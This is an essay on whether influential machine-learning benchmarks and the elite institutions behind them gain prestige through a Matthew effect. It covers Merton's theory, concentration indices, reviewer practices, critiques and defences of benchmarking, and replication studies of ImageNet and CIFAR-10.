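# The Matthew Effect in Machine-Learning Benchmarks: How Influential Datasets and the Institutions Behind Them Gain Prestige

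## Benchmarks, prestige and the Matthew effect

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To show that a new method works, researchers run it on a benchmark, a dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule that many groups share so that they can compare results. A few benchmarks attract most of the use, and many of those come from elite universities and large companies. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) suggested that this is a case of the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert K. Merton's name for the tendency of people who already have recognition to get more credit than others for comparable work.

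The suggestion is hard to test, partly because people use "Matthew effect" to mean at least three different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how benchmarks work and what Merton argued.

### How a benchmark works

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is one of the simplest benchmarks. It has the four parts that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, find in benchmarks generally. The problem is to name the digit, from zero to nine, in a small greyscale picture. The dataset is split into a training set and a test set. The metric is accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly. The leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score.

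Most of the scheme's value lies in the split. Researchers may do what they like with the training set, but they hold the test set out of training, so a model that has merely memorised its examples gains nothing by it. For a model f and a test set of n pictures, the average error is

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is the correct digit, and ℓ is 0 when the model's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. Accuracy is one minus this number. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the test error is a fair estimate of the error on fresh pictures: the test items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Even then the estimate covers only pictures of the same kind. A high MNIST score is weak evidence that a model can read a doctor's prescription.

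Suppose the best MNIST score is 99.87%, which is about what current methods achieve. A researcher trains a model in a new way on the same training set and scores 99.89% on the same test set. The researcher then publishes a paper with a table of earlier methods, the new one in bold at the bottom, and claims a new state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported so far. MNIST's test set holds 10,000 images, so the improvement is two more images classified correctly. Researchers now regard MNIST as solved because the remaining gains are this small.

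Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. They call this convention the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A score on a dataset that nobody else has used cannot be compared with earlier results, so researchers who need a comparison choose datasets that already have scores. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, appears in more than 15,000 papers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

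Developers now train language models on enormous scrapes of the internet, which makes it hard to know what a model was exposed to before the test, and they test a single model on many benchmarks at once. Benchmark scores still carry prestige. Heads of technology companies have cited their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

### What Merton argued

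*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws largely on interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. Merton later wrote that he had used so much of her material that the paper should have carried both names. The laureates said repeatedly that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for contributions just as good. Merton named the effect after the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

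The argument depends on the contributions being comparable. If famous scientists got more credit only because they did better work, there would be nothing to explain. Merton therefore concentrated on two situations in which the work is of nearly equal quality. The first is the joint paper. A laureate in chemistry observed that readers remember his name on it and forget the others. The second is the discovery that two people make independently. A laureate in physics had been irritated as a young man to see someone famous get the credit for something he himself had also worked out, and he now suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

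Merton reasonably gave this testimony weight because it came from beneficiaries, who had no grievance to air. But recollections can establish only that the effect happens, and are a poor guide to how often it happens or how much it matters. Merton did have one striking story about editors and referees, in which a committee of the British Association turned down a paper that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. He admitted that evidence of this sort was mostly "anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

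*The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) offers better evidence than Merton had twenty years earlier. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby had published two papers from a fully shared project, back to back in the same journal issue, and swapped the order of their names between them. The paper with Lewontin as senior author drew some 525 citations, and the one with Hubby as senior author some 310. Lewontin was better known among the population geneticists who made up the audience, and both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported what the method had found.

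Stephen Cole's broader study of American physicists found that, among papers that eventually received similar numbers of citations, those by authors with higher reputations were more likely to be cited within a year of publication. Physicists with little reputation also did better if they worked in a highly rated department. Cole used later citations to measure quality, but these partly reflect reputation too, so the papers were only roughly matched for quality.

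Merton attributed this behavior mostly to scientists' shortage of time, though vanity and deference also play some part. He cited a survey from the early 1960s suggesting that about half of the research reports in core psychology journals would each be read by 1% or less of psychologists. Between 15% and 23% of readers' choices of article were based on who the author was. A familiar name helps readers decide quickly what to read, and Merton thought that science gains when good work by known people spreads fast. Unknown researchers, however, are at a disadvantage. He gave the example of Gregor Mendel, who was so disappointed by the silence that met his papers on heredity that he refused to publish his later results. A researcher who has to pick a benchmark from thousands of datasets is in much the same position as those psychologists.

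### Credit as capital

Merton called recognition by peers the basic outside reward of scientific research and argued that the others (income, promotion, and access to equipment and capable people) derive from it. A scientist whose paper wins notice has a better chance of getting a good post and a grant. The grant pays for students and instruments, which make the next paper better, or at least quicker to produce. Merton's term for this process is cumulative advantage. Small initial differences in training, location or resources bring further advantages, and the gap between the haves and the have-nots widens.

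Institutions go through the same cycle. In 1983, two thirds of the 500 US National Science Foundation graduate fellows chose to study at just fifteen universities. Merton had reported in 1968 that six universities, which awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, had trained 69% of the doctoral graduates who went on to win Nobel prizes. These figures show how concentrated talent was, but not that anyone got undue credit, because the six universities may have chosen better students and taught them better.

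Merton did not expect the gap to widen indefinitely. He pointed out that Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller together had gathered only about a third of the American laureates. He guessed that the gap is limited because ambitious young scientists leave departments where a senior scientist would overshadow them, rich universities have poor departments that smaller rivals can outbid, and democratic governments prefer to distribute money widely. The funding figures he quotes also give no sign of ever-growing concentration. Ten institutions received 38% of federal support in 1962, and ten universities received about 28% of federal money for academic research and development in 1981, though the two percentages may not cover the same funds.

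Scientists can also gain credit from where their work appears. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, followed 144,314 Polish scientists over thirty years and found that the most productive tenth differed from the rest almost entirely in the top tier of journals. They write that scientists can convert the prestige of such journals into grants. A funder who cannot judge a paper can still recognise the journal's name and point to it when someone questions the decision. Benchmark scores can be used in a similar way, and Koch and colleagues call strong benchmark performance a form of "scientific capital".

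### Three claims under one name

With this in hand, it is possible to separate the claims that people make when they say that benchmarks show a Matthew effect.

The weakest claim is that a few datasets get most of the use. This could have almost any cause, since the popular datasets might be better, older or free.

A stronger claim is that early success leads to later success, which is called cumulative advantage. Its standard formal model is preferential attachment, in which each newcomer chooses an option with a probability that rises with its popularity. In the simplest version, if dataset i has xᵢ uses so far, the next paper uses it with probability xᵢ / Σxⱼ. Suppose two datasets of identical quality, A and B, have one use each. The next paper is equally likely to use either. If it uses A, the paper after that uses A with probability two thirds. Over thousands of papers, A's share settles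 at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one run out of five, one of the datasets ends up with at least 90% of all use. Luck in the first few rounds can produce this gap even though the datasets are equally good and who made them plays no role in the model.

The strongest claim is that status brings reward beyond quality. Sociologists call this a status effect, which Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, define as a difference in recognition due to a person's or organisation's standing, with the quality of the work held constant. For benchmarks, it would mean that, of two equally good datasets, the one from a famous laboratory gets more use because of the laboratory's fame. Only this is the Matthew effect in Merton's strict sense, since he wrote in 1988 that the claim requires contributions to be identical in quality "or at least much the same".

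Cumulative advantage and status effects are easy to confuse because high status can help in two ways. Azoulay and colleagues point out that it may lead others to judge the same work more favorably, or may attract money and talent that improve the quality of later work. A well-known company, for example, can afford to have people label millions of images by hand. If the resulting dataset is the best available, researchers who choose it are judging its quality correctly, even though the company's status helped to fund it. Merton wrote about both effects, and much of the later literature doesn't distinguish between them.

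### Two ways to measure concentration

Measuring the inequality is the easy part, though even here the choice of index matters. Studies of benchmarks usually count dataset usages, where one usage is one paper's use of one dataset, so that a paper that uses three datasets counts three times. The commonest index is the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is 0 when all datasets get equal use and approaches 1 as a single dataset takes everything. For n datasets with usages x₁ to xₙ and a mean of x̄, Koch and colleagues compute it as

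G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

For four datasets with 90, 5, 3 and 2 usages, the six differences between pairs are 85, 87, 88, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 266. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 532. The mean is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G = 532/800 = 0.665. This is low for a case in which one dataset has 90% of the use, because with only four datasets the formula cannot go above 0.75. Multiplying by n/(n−1), here 4/3, corrects for this and gives 0.887. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank income figures that put Slovenia at about 0.25, the United States at 0.41 and South Africa at 0.63.

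The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares. For the same four datasets it is 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02², or about 0.81. Small shares add almost nothing once squared, so the HHI is high only when one or a few holders dominate.

The Gini coefficient and the HHI can give very different impressions of concentration. Suppose that 10 institutions out of 100 each account for 9% of all usages, and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.80, higher than income inequality in any country, but the HHI is only about 0.08, roughly what twelve equal competitors would produce. The Gini is more useful for judging whether most institutions lack influence, and the HHI for judging whether a single institution could set the agenda. The reverse can also happen. If two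 datasets split a field evenly, the Gini is 0 and the HHI is 0.5.

The Gini also depends on which datasets are counted. Adding four unused datasets to the earlier example raises the uncorrected Gini from 0.665 to 0.83 but leaves the HHI unchanged. Koch and colleagues exclude datasets that nobody but their creators has used. Both indices measure only how unequal use is, and a Gini of 0.9 could result from merit, luck or prestige.

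The dispute over benchmarks is about which of these causes is at work and whether prestige is the right explanation. Koch and colleagues argue that recognised benchmarks lend credibility to the researchers who compete on them, so the benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain outsized prestige. Defenders of concentration reply that a field cannot compare results without common tests, and that the leading datasets became dominant on merit. Others argue that funders and companies steer the field through the work they pay for, regardless of how prestige is distributed.

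## The case that benchmarks add to the prestige of elite institutions

Koch and colleagues start from what readers can learn from a benchmark score. Suppose a researcher has found a new way to recognise crops in satellite pictures. She can test it on a specialised collection of satellite pictures or on ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that has long been the leading benchmark in computer vision. She would learn more about how well her method recognises crops from the satellite collection. Most readers, however, can judge an ImageNet score at once but have never heard of the satellite collection and would not know whether 91% is a good score on it.

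A high ImageNet score is evidence that a method works, at least on photographs of that sort. It also suggests that the researcher can keep up with the strong groups that have competed on ImageNet for years. Koch and colleagues call this second benefit "social credibility" and argue that it is confounded with scientific validity. Readers see one number and cannot easily tell how much of their respect for the paper comes from the method and how much from its association with those groups. The researcher gains this credibility even if another dataset suits her problem better, which gives her a reason to choose ImageNet anyway.

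Koch and colleagues argue that a famous dataset gives more credibility to the people who compete on it, which attracts more of them and makes the dataset more famous. They conclude that benchmarks which succeed in this way, along with their elite makers, end up with "outsized stature". They "posit" this Matthew effect but do not test it, and their data on how often papers use each dataset cannot show why anyone chose one. They also suggest that benchmarks let a few institutions shape the field's research agenda, but say that empirical support for this is beyond the scope of their paper. Four years later, Freiesleben and Zezulka wrote that the question of who has the power to establish benchmarks had only begun to receive attention.

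The choice of dataset can change which method looks best. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) reports that in many problems with satellite data, a random forest, a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, works better than the highly regarded neural networks called Vision Transformers. Satellites also carry sensors that record more than the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph, so researchers have to simplify that data to fit a model trained on ImageNet.

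A dataset's standing can also discourage people from checking it. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) reviewed recent papers that used standard datasets and found little discussion of whether the labels suited the purpose. It also examined 20 Newsgroups, a popular collection of messages from online discussion groups, and judged its labels too imprecise for high accuracy to support any conclusion. This fits the idea that researchers take well-known datasets on trust, but it doesn't address whether the datasets' makers benefit from that trust.

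### From a dataset to a reputation

Several things have to happen before an elite institution gains credibility from a benchmark. First, a well-resourced group has to build a dataset that others cannot easily match. This step is well documented. Collecting and labelling data on a large scale takes a lot of money and labour, and Koch and colleagues add that some datasets need material that only a few institutions hold, such as anonymised medical records or self-driving car logs.

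Researchers elsewhere then have to notice the dataset, and the institution's name plausibly helps, since nobody can inspect thousands of datasets. This is an inference, because Koch and colleagues do not compare similar datasets from famous and obscure makers. Some indirect evidence comes from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2023), which runs the main conferences on language processing. Papers at its 2023 conference received higher scores when reviewers believed they had guessed who wrote them. The organisers thought that social effects at least partly explained why papers already circulating in public did better in review. But reviewers may know an author without being impressed by them, and they were scoring papers rather than choosing datasets.

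Next, early users publish their scores. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how teams can choose a dataset casually, because it is convenient or available. If a team's model succeeds and others cite it, later teams with similar models have to use the same dataset to show that theirs are better. The early scores become baselines that newcomers have to beat. Anyone who later builds a better dataset usually has to present it alongside the old one, and researchers treat the new one as a supplement. Orr and Kang use the term "peer-washing" to describe how repeated use comes to be treated as a check on quality.

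GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018 to test general language understanding, illustrates the need for baselines. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) manually checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that every one reported GLUE results. Yet seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate, which is only a small part of understanding language. Because the check covered only successful papers, it shows how uniform the practice had become among them, but not what happened to papers that left GLUE out.

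Papers that use a dataset normally cite its makers, and these citations are the makers' best-documented benefit. Rolnick and colleagues report that ImageNet, MS COCO (another set of labelled photographs) and OpenAI Gym (a collection of simulated environments) received a combined 26,000 citations in 2023.

Finally, the makers have to turn those citations into staff, money and attention for the next benchmark. Merton described scientists and universities doing this with ordinary research, but it is again an inference that benchmark makers do the same. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list prestige, citations, trust and institutional influence among the rewards of benchmarking, but they are describing laboratories that top the leaderboards, which may not be the ones that made the benchmarks.

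The best-documented steps are the cost of building a dataset, the need for baselines, and the citations. Except for the cost, these steps would work just as well for a dataset from an unknown college. The other two steps give elite institutions a special advantage, through the appeal of their name and the use of citations to gain resources, but have the least evidence behind them.

### What reviewers ask for

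Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers help decide which papers get in. If the reviewers expect to see certain datasets, the habit of using them becomes almost a requirement.

Researchers were relying on a few familiar datasets well before deep learning dominated the field. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) complained that papers on new algorithms increasingly followed a template of reporting results on well-known datasets, such as those in the public archive at the University of California, Irvine. She quoted a journal editor who had made a similar complaint in 1992.

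Experienced authors say that reviewers push them to use established benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues write that every machine-learning researcher eventually gets a review objecting that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset", or that its performance on dataset Z is not state of the art. They expect reviewers to keep asking for an established benchmark whether or not it suits the paper. Rolnick and colleagues, who work on applications such as climate and health, report that reviewers who do not recognise a paper's datasets often ask for the standard ones, even when the unfamiliar datasets are high-quality and have suitable baselines. These personal accounts may overstate the problem, because people remember unfair reviews better than fair ones.

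Reviewers sometimes have good reason to ask for results on a particular dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that, where several benchmarks coexist, researchers may report only those on which their models do well. A result on a dataset the researchers did not choose gives some protection against this.

The ACL's 2023 conference let authors flag problems with the reviews they received. According to *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), authors flagged 12.9% of about 12,600 reviews. The most common complaint, made about 678 reviews (5.4%), was that the reviewer had relied on a shortcut such as "not novel", "too simple" or "not SOTA". The conference counted all these shortcuts together, so its figures don't show how many reviewers objected to a missing SOTA result. Authors complained most about reviews with low scores, and comments from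 the senior reviewers who handled the flags suggest that many of the flags were not fully justified. But some authors withdrew their papers, possibly because they saw no chance of persuading a bad reviewer.

In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts identify the shortcuts in 500 passages from the "weaknesses" sections of reviews. The most common was asking for extra experiments without properly justifying them. This is consistent with reviewers always wanting one more benchmark, but an extra experiment could equally be a test in another language or a variation on the paper's own method. GPT-4 had picked out the passages as likely examples of lazy reviewing, so the results show which shortcuts are common among doubtful remarks, not how common such remarks are.

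Conference organisers evidently think the problem is real, because they write rules against it. ACL Rolling Review, the system that collects reviews for the ACL's conferences, tells reviewers that state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". A paper may instead offer a method that is cheaper to run or easier to interpret, and reviewers should not reject a paper for lacking extra experiments if it has already supported its claims. The list of shortcuts that reviewers should avoid grew from eight entries in 2020, when the organisers of an earlier conference began it, to fourteen by 2023.

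NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* tell reviewers to expect "non-standard" datasets in papers about a specific real-world use and to encourage such datasets where the use justifies them. The guidelines also say that theory papers need not compete with the best applied models. However, most submissions fall into a general category whose guidance has no such instruction about datasets.

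The acceptance figures suggest that reviewers are less rigid than these complaints imply. At the 2023 ACL conference, most of the less conventional types of paper had a higher acceptance rate than "NLP engineering", the category for most papers that try to improve on the state of the art. The main conference also accepted 28% of direct submissions about datasets and evaluation, compared with 21% of direct submissions overall. The organisers had made a special effort that year to find reviewers interested in each type of paper, which may have helped. The figures also do not show which datasets the accepted papers used.

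Review records won't show all of the pressure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson as arguing that when high-status publication depends on state-of-the-art accuracy, the safest choice is to make small advances on proven methods. An author who thinks this way will add the ImageNet results before submitting, without a reviewer having to ask.

### How a small lead grows

A toy model helps to show how much work popularity can do by itself. Suppose that two equally good benchmarks, A and B, have 6 and 4 users. Each newcomer picks one, and picks A with probability

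p = aᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ)

where a and b are the current numbers of users and the exponent k sets how heavily popularity counts.

When k is 1, this is ordinary preferential attachment. The next newcomer picks A with probability 0.6, so A's expected total is 6.6 users out of 11, which is still 60%. The same is true for every later newcomer, so A's expected share stays at 60%. Its actual share may drift far from that, and B ends up ahead in about a quarter of runs. An early lead is an advantage under this rule, but it doesn't tend to grow.

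When k is 1.5, the next user chooses A with probability 14.7/22.7, or about 0.65, because 6^1.5 is about 14.7 and 4^1.5 is 8. That is more than A's current share, so its share rises on average, and its chances improve as its share grows.

| A's current share of users | Chance that A wins the next user, k = 1 | Chance that A wins the next user, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
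| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

In the long run, one benchmark attracts almost every newcomer. If A starts with 6 and B with 4, that benchmark is A about four times out of five, even though the two are equally good.

The value of k is an empirical matter, and Koch and colleagues do not estimate it. It could exceed 1, because a reviewer who wants to see a familiar dataset will probably name the most familiar one, and an author who needs baselines will look for the dataset that has the most. Other factors could lower k, since a very popular benchmark may become too easy, and a researcher may want to stand out by using a new one.

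So far the model contains no institutions. A famous name could have won A its first two extra users, or prestige could affect every choice. Suppose that k is 1 but newcomers give each use of A 20% more weight because they admire its makers. A then wins the next user with probability 7.2/11.2, or 0.64, and its share creeps towards 100% because the preference never goes away. Only versions like these are a Matthew effect in Merton's strict sense. An observer would find them hard to tell apart from the version with k at 1.5, because in each case one benchmark pulls steadily ahead.

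### Benchmarking as a sport

Orr and Kang explain historically why researchers came to care so much about scores. They define a sport as a domain in which people compete for recognition under standardised rules, and they see a benchmark dataset as the court on which machine-learning researchers play. Basketball courts have the same markings everywhere, so a win in Toronto is comparable with a win in New Orleans.

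An early example comes from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Around 1960, W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories wanted copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He called it an "unintended, incomplete" standard and thought a formal one should be better planned, but researchers adopted it anyway. The data was also useful for checking reported results. One method's inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on their own data, but its accuracy was only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky tested it on theirs.

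This example shows how a dataset can become a standard almost by accident, but it is weaker support for the prestige argument. Although Bell Labs was famous, Orr and Kang attribute the dataset's success to its early arrival and easy availability, and they present no evidence that the Bell Labs name mattered.

In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA made shared tests a routine part of the work it funded. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, ran one as a public contest. It offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and released 100 million customer ratings. Few researchers outside large companies had ever had access to so much data. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winners, who passed the threshold in 2009, had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used their system because the gain in accuracy did not seem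 worth the engineering effort.

The Netflix Prize fits Koch and colleagues' argument better than Highleyman's punch cards do. Netflix had data that nobody else could collect, and it set the rules. Tens of thousands of people worked on its problem, and the winners became known for a score that was of little practical use to the company. But Netflix also paid a large prize and advertised the contest, so the money may have done more to attract entrants than any credibility they could gain by competing.

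Orr and Kang say that they picked three particularly striking cases and that these are not the whole history of benchmarking. They also warn that some areas, such as voice synthesis and music generation, may not follow the pattern. All three cases were successes, so learning what makes a dataset catch on would also require studying datasets that researchers ignored, including any from famous laboratories.

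### Benchmarking as structural injustice

Branford and Kraft accept much of this picture and ask what is morally wrong with it. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that oppression consists of social arrangements that limit people's ability to develop and express themselves. They find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking and largely set aside the fifth, violence.

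Exploitation, in Young's sense, is a steady transfer of the benefits of one group's work to another group. Branford and Kraft see this when researchers everywhere work to improve scores on benchmarks that powerful institutions chose, and those institutions are the ones with the money to turn the improvements into products. Marginalisation means being shut out of useful participation. Branford and Kraft's examples are laboratories that cannot afford the computing power to compete and researchers who work on languages that the popular benchmarks leave out.

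Powerlessness is subtler, because it affects people who do take part. Anyone may publish a benchmark, but few can get the field to adopt it, so most researchers compete on terms they had no say in. The last face, cultural imperialism, means treating one group's outlook as the neutral norm. For example, most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and a model that does well on them may still be considered good at language in general.

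On Young's theory, the result can be unjust even if the researcher who picks ImageNet, the reviewer who asks for a familiar comparison and the company that gives away a dataset all act reasonably. Branford and Kraft add a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. A structural injustice is "pure" if it arises from acceptable behaviour and nobody can put it right, "avoidable" if powerful agents could change it but fail to, and "deliberate" if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is homelessness in rich states. Branford and Kraft also class benchmarking as avoidable because, they argue, well-funded laboratories benefit from the present arrangement and could change it. They do not think that these laboratories designed it to cause harm.

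They anticipate the reply that benchmarks are open to everyone, and answer that small laboratories can contribute improvements but mostly large companies can scale them up and sell them. They also consider the reply that advanced research is simply expensive, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy because the leading benchmarks reward a narrow kind of progress that takes a lot of computing power.

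The paper is conceptual and contains no new data. Branford and Kraft rely on Koch and colleagues and on later studies for the claim that elite institutions make the most influential benchmarks, so their argument cannot independently confirm the Matthew effect. They add a reason to care about the effect even if the leading datasets are good and their makers well-meaning.

It is hard to deny Branford and Kraft's charge that most researchers have little say over which benchmarks the field adopts. It is less clear that large laboratories could change this, since thousands of authors and reviewers would also have to change their expectations, and Branford and Kraft say that collective action will be necessary. Exploitation is the hardest charge to establish, because a small laboratory that downloads ImageNet adds to its creators' fame but also gets millions of labelled pictures that it could not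 have afforded to produce.

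## The case that concentration is useful and earned

Defenders of concentration can accept that benchmarks bring prestige, which they see as either a side effect of something useful or a fair reward for good work. Part of their case is that small laboratories get free images from ImageNet.

### Comparing results takes a shared test

Suppose twenty groups each have a method for recognising faces, and each has tested it only on its own collection of photographs. To find out which method is best, someone would have to run all twenty methods on all twenty collections, which takes 400 experiments. A twenty-first group with its own method and photographs would add 41 more. If everyone uses the same collection, twenty experiments are enough and the newcomer adds one.

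Koch and colleagues accept this argument. They write that a single agreed measure lets researchers quickly see what a contribution is worth, with less reliance on slower checks such as peer review, and that this has helped the field advance unusually fast. They also call some focus on a particular benchmark "both necessary and healthy", because researchers have to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good. They worry about how far the concentration has gone. Two of them, Denton and Hanna, also worked on *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022), which criticises benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. They and their co-authors "do not deny the utility" of tests such as GLUE and ImageNet. Cebrian and colleagues, who scored benchmarks by their citations and the popularity of their code, see concentration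 partly as infrastructure that helps researchers coordinate.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits the speed of recent progress in machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in open challenges with a public dataset, a fixed metric and a leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that anyone can get all of this immediately and without permission, ideally with a single line of code. A researcher who hears about a new result can be running a modified version of the experiment within minutes.

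Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a challenge are all necessary by considering what happens when each is missing. If researchers share data and code but have no challenge, they lack a defined task and a score to improve. The Netflix Prize had data and a challenge but no general sharing of code, so competitors could see who was ahead but could not build on the leader's work. In much clinical research the patient records are private, so outsiders can read about a method and its results but cannot check them. When all three are present, people copy the best method, adjust it until it scores higher, and publish the new version for others to copy.

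Donoho's account of why the field moves fast is plausible, but he supports it mostly by comparing fields and drawing on almost fifty years of experience. Machine learning also received an enormous amount of money in the same decade. Donoho mentions thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars spent on computing, and it is hard to know how fast the field would have moved with the sharing but without the money.

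One of Donoho's stories suggests that ease of use, more than prestige, can lead to concentration. He was working with a biologist when Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, began to spread. At first they wondered whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist reported that researchers now had to present their data with Seurat or "no one will take you seriously". Donoho studied several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to pick up and use. A dataset could become dominant in the same way. But reputation may have helped too, because the paper that made Seurat known had appeared in a leading journal. And what began as convenience soon became the kind of social pressure that Koch and colleagues describe.

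Another limit of the coordination argument is that it justifies sharing a benchmark within each task, but not having the same few institutions supply the benchmarks for every task. Suppose machine learning had 100 tasks of equal size, everyone working on a task used the same benchmark, and each benchmark came from a different institution. Researchers could still compare their results, yet no institution would account for more than 1% of dataset usages.

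Donoho's examples show that a standard can come from outside the big technology companies. CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has run since 1994. Donoho names a molecular biophysicist at the University of Maryland as its driving force. Entrants had been improving their predictions for years before the AI company DeepMind entered and won. Donoho also lists as an open research question whether shared datasets are skewing people's view of what is important.

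### Free data and expensive computing

When a rich institution pays for a dataset and gives it away, poorer groups can work on the same problem as everyone else. Koch and colleagues list this among the advantages of benchmarks, and it is hard to dispute.

They add in a footnote, however, that developing models still takes a lot of resources. How much it takes depends heavily on the size of the dataset. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compares ImageNet with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each, so there is about 2,400 times as much image data to process. Many researchers could try new ideas on CIFAR-10, but for a long time many groups lacked the resources to experiment with new model designs on ImageNet.

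Small datasets can partly make up for this. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes how researchers would search for a promising design on CIFAR-10 and then scale it up to ImageNet. Popular models rank in much the same order on both datasets, so a poor group could learn a good deal from CIFAR-10. But if readers and reviewers give credibility to ImageNet scores, as Koch and colleagues argue, a group that can afford only the CIFAR-10 experiments may find a good idea and a richer group may get the credit.

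The gap is wider with language models. Donoho wrote in 2023 that the largest training runs cost far more than any academic laboratory could afford, with annual costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and heading for billions. He also complained that the leading companies, apart from Meta, often shared neither their data nor their models. A free test is less useful to researchers who can neither train a competitive model nor examine the top-ranked ones.

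The access argument supports the view that researchers are better off when rich institutions share their datasets, but it doesn't establish that everyone who downloads a benchmark has a fair chance of doing well on it. Hardt, who defends benchmarks on scientific grounds, says he is "particularly drawn" to the claim that they give large technology companies a structural advantage.

### Why benchmarks worked although researchers broke the rules

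Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". By the textbook, researchers should lock the test set away and use it as little as possible. Instead, they put their test sets on the internet, where people downloaded them millions of times and kept adjusting their models to raise their scores.

A simple calculation shows why this ought to have caused trouble. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 10,000 pictures. Chance alone moves the measured accuracy up or down by a typical amount of

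√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose that researchers try 1,000 variants of the model, none of them any better than the original. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will score about 1.3 points too high. Its inventors could publish it as a new state of the art although nothing has improved. Real variants make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but whole communities have used the same test sets for years. If all those adjustments had fitted models to the quirks of particular pictures, a decade of apparent progress on ImageNet might have been largely an illusion.

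In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. The following year they extended the experiment to ImageNet.

They tried to repeat every step that ImageNet's makers had taken. They collected photographs from Flickr, the same image-sharing site, choosing pictures uploaded at around the same time. They hired workers through the same online marketplace and showed them 48 pictures at a time, asking them to select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The final set had 10,000 photographs, ten for each of ImageNet's classes. They also made a set of 2,000 for CIFAR-10, with two graduate students in place of the original student labellers.

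They tested models from about a decade of research, including more than 60 for ImageNet. Where possible, they downloaded models that other people had trained, which is a good example of the sharing Donoho has in mind. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. When counting an answer as correct if it was among a model's top five guesses, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

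| ImageNet model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
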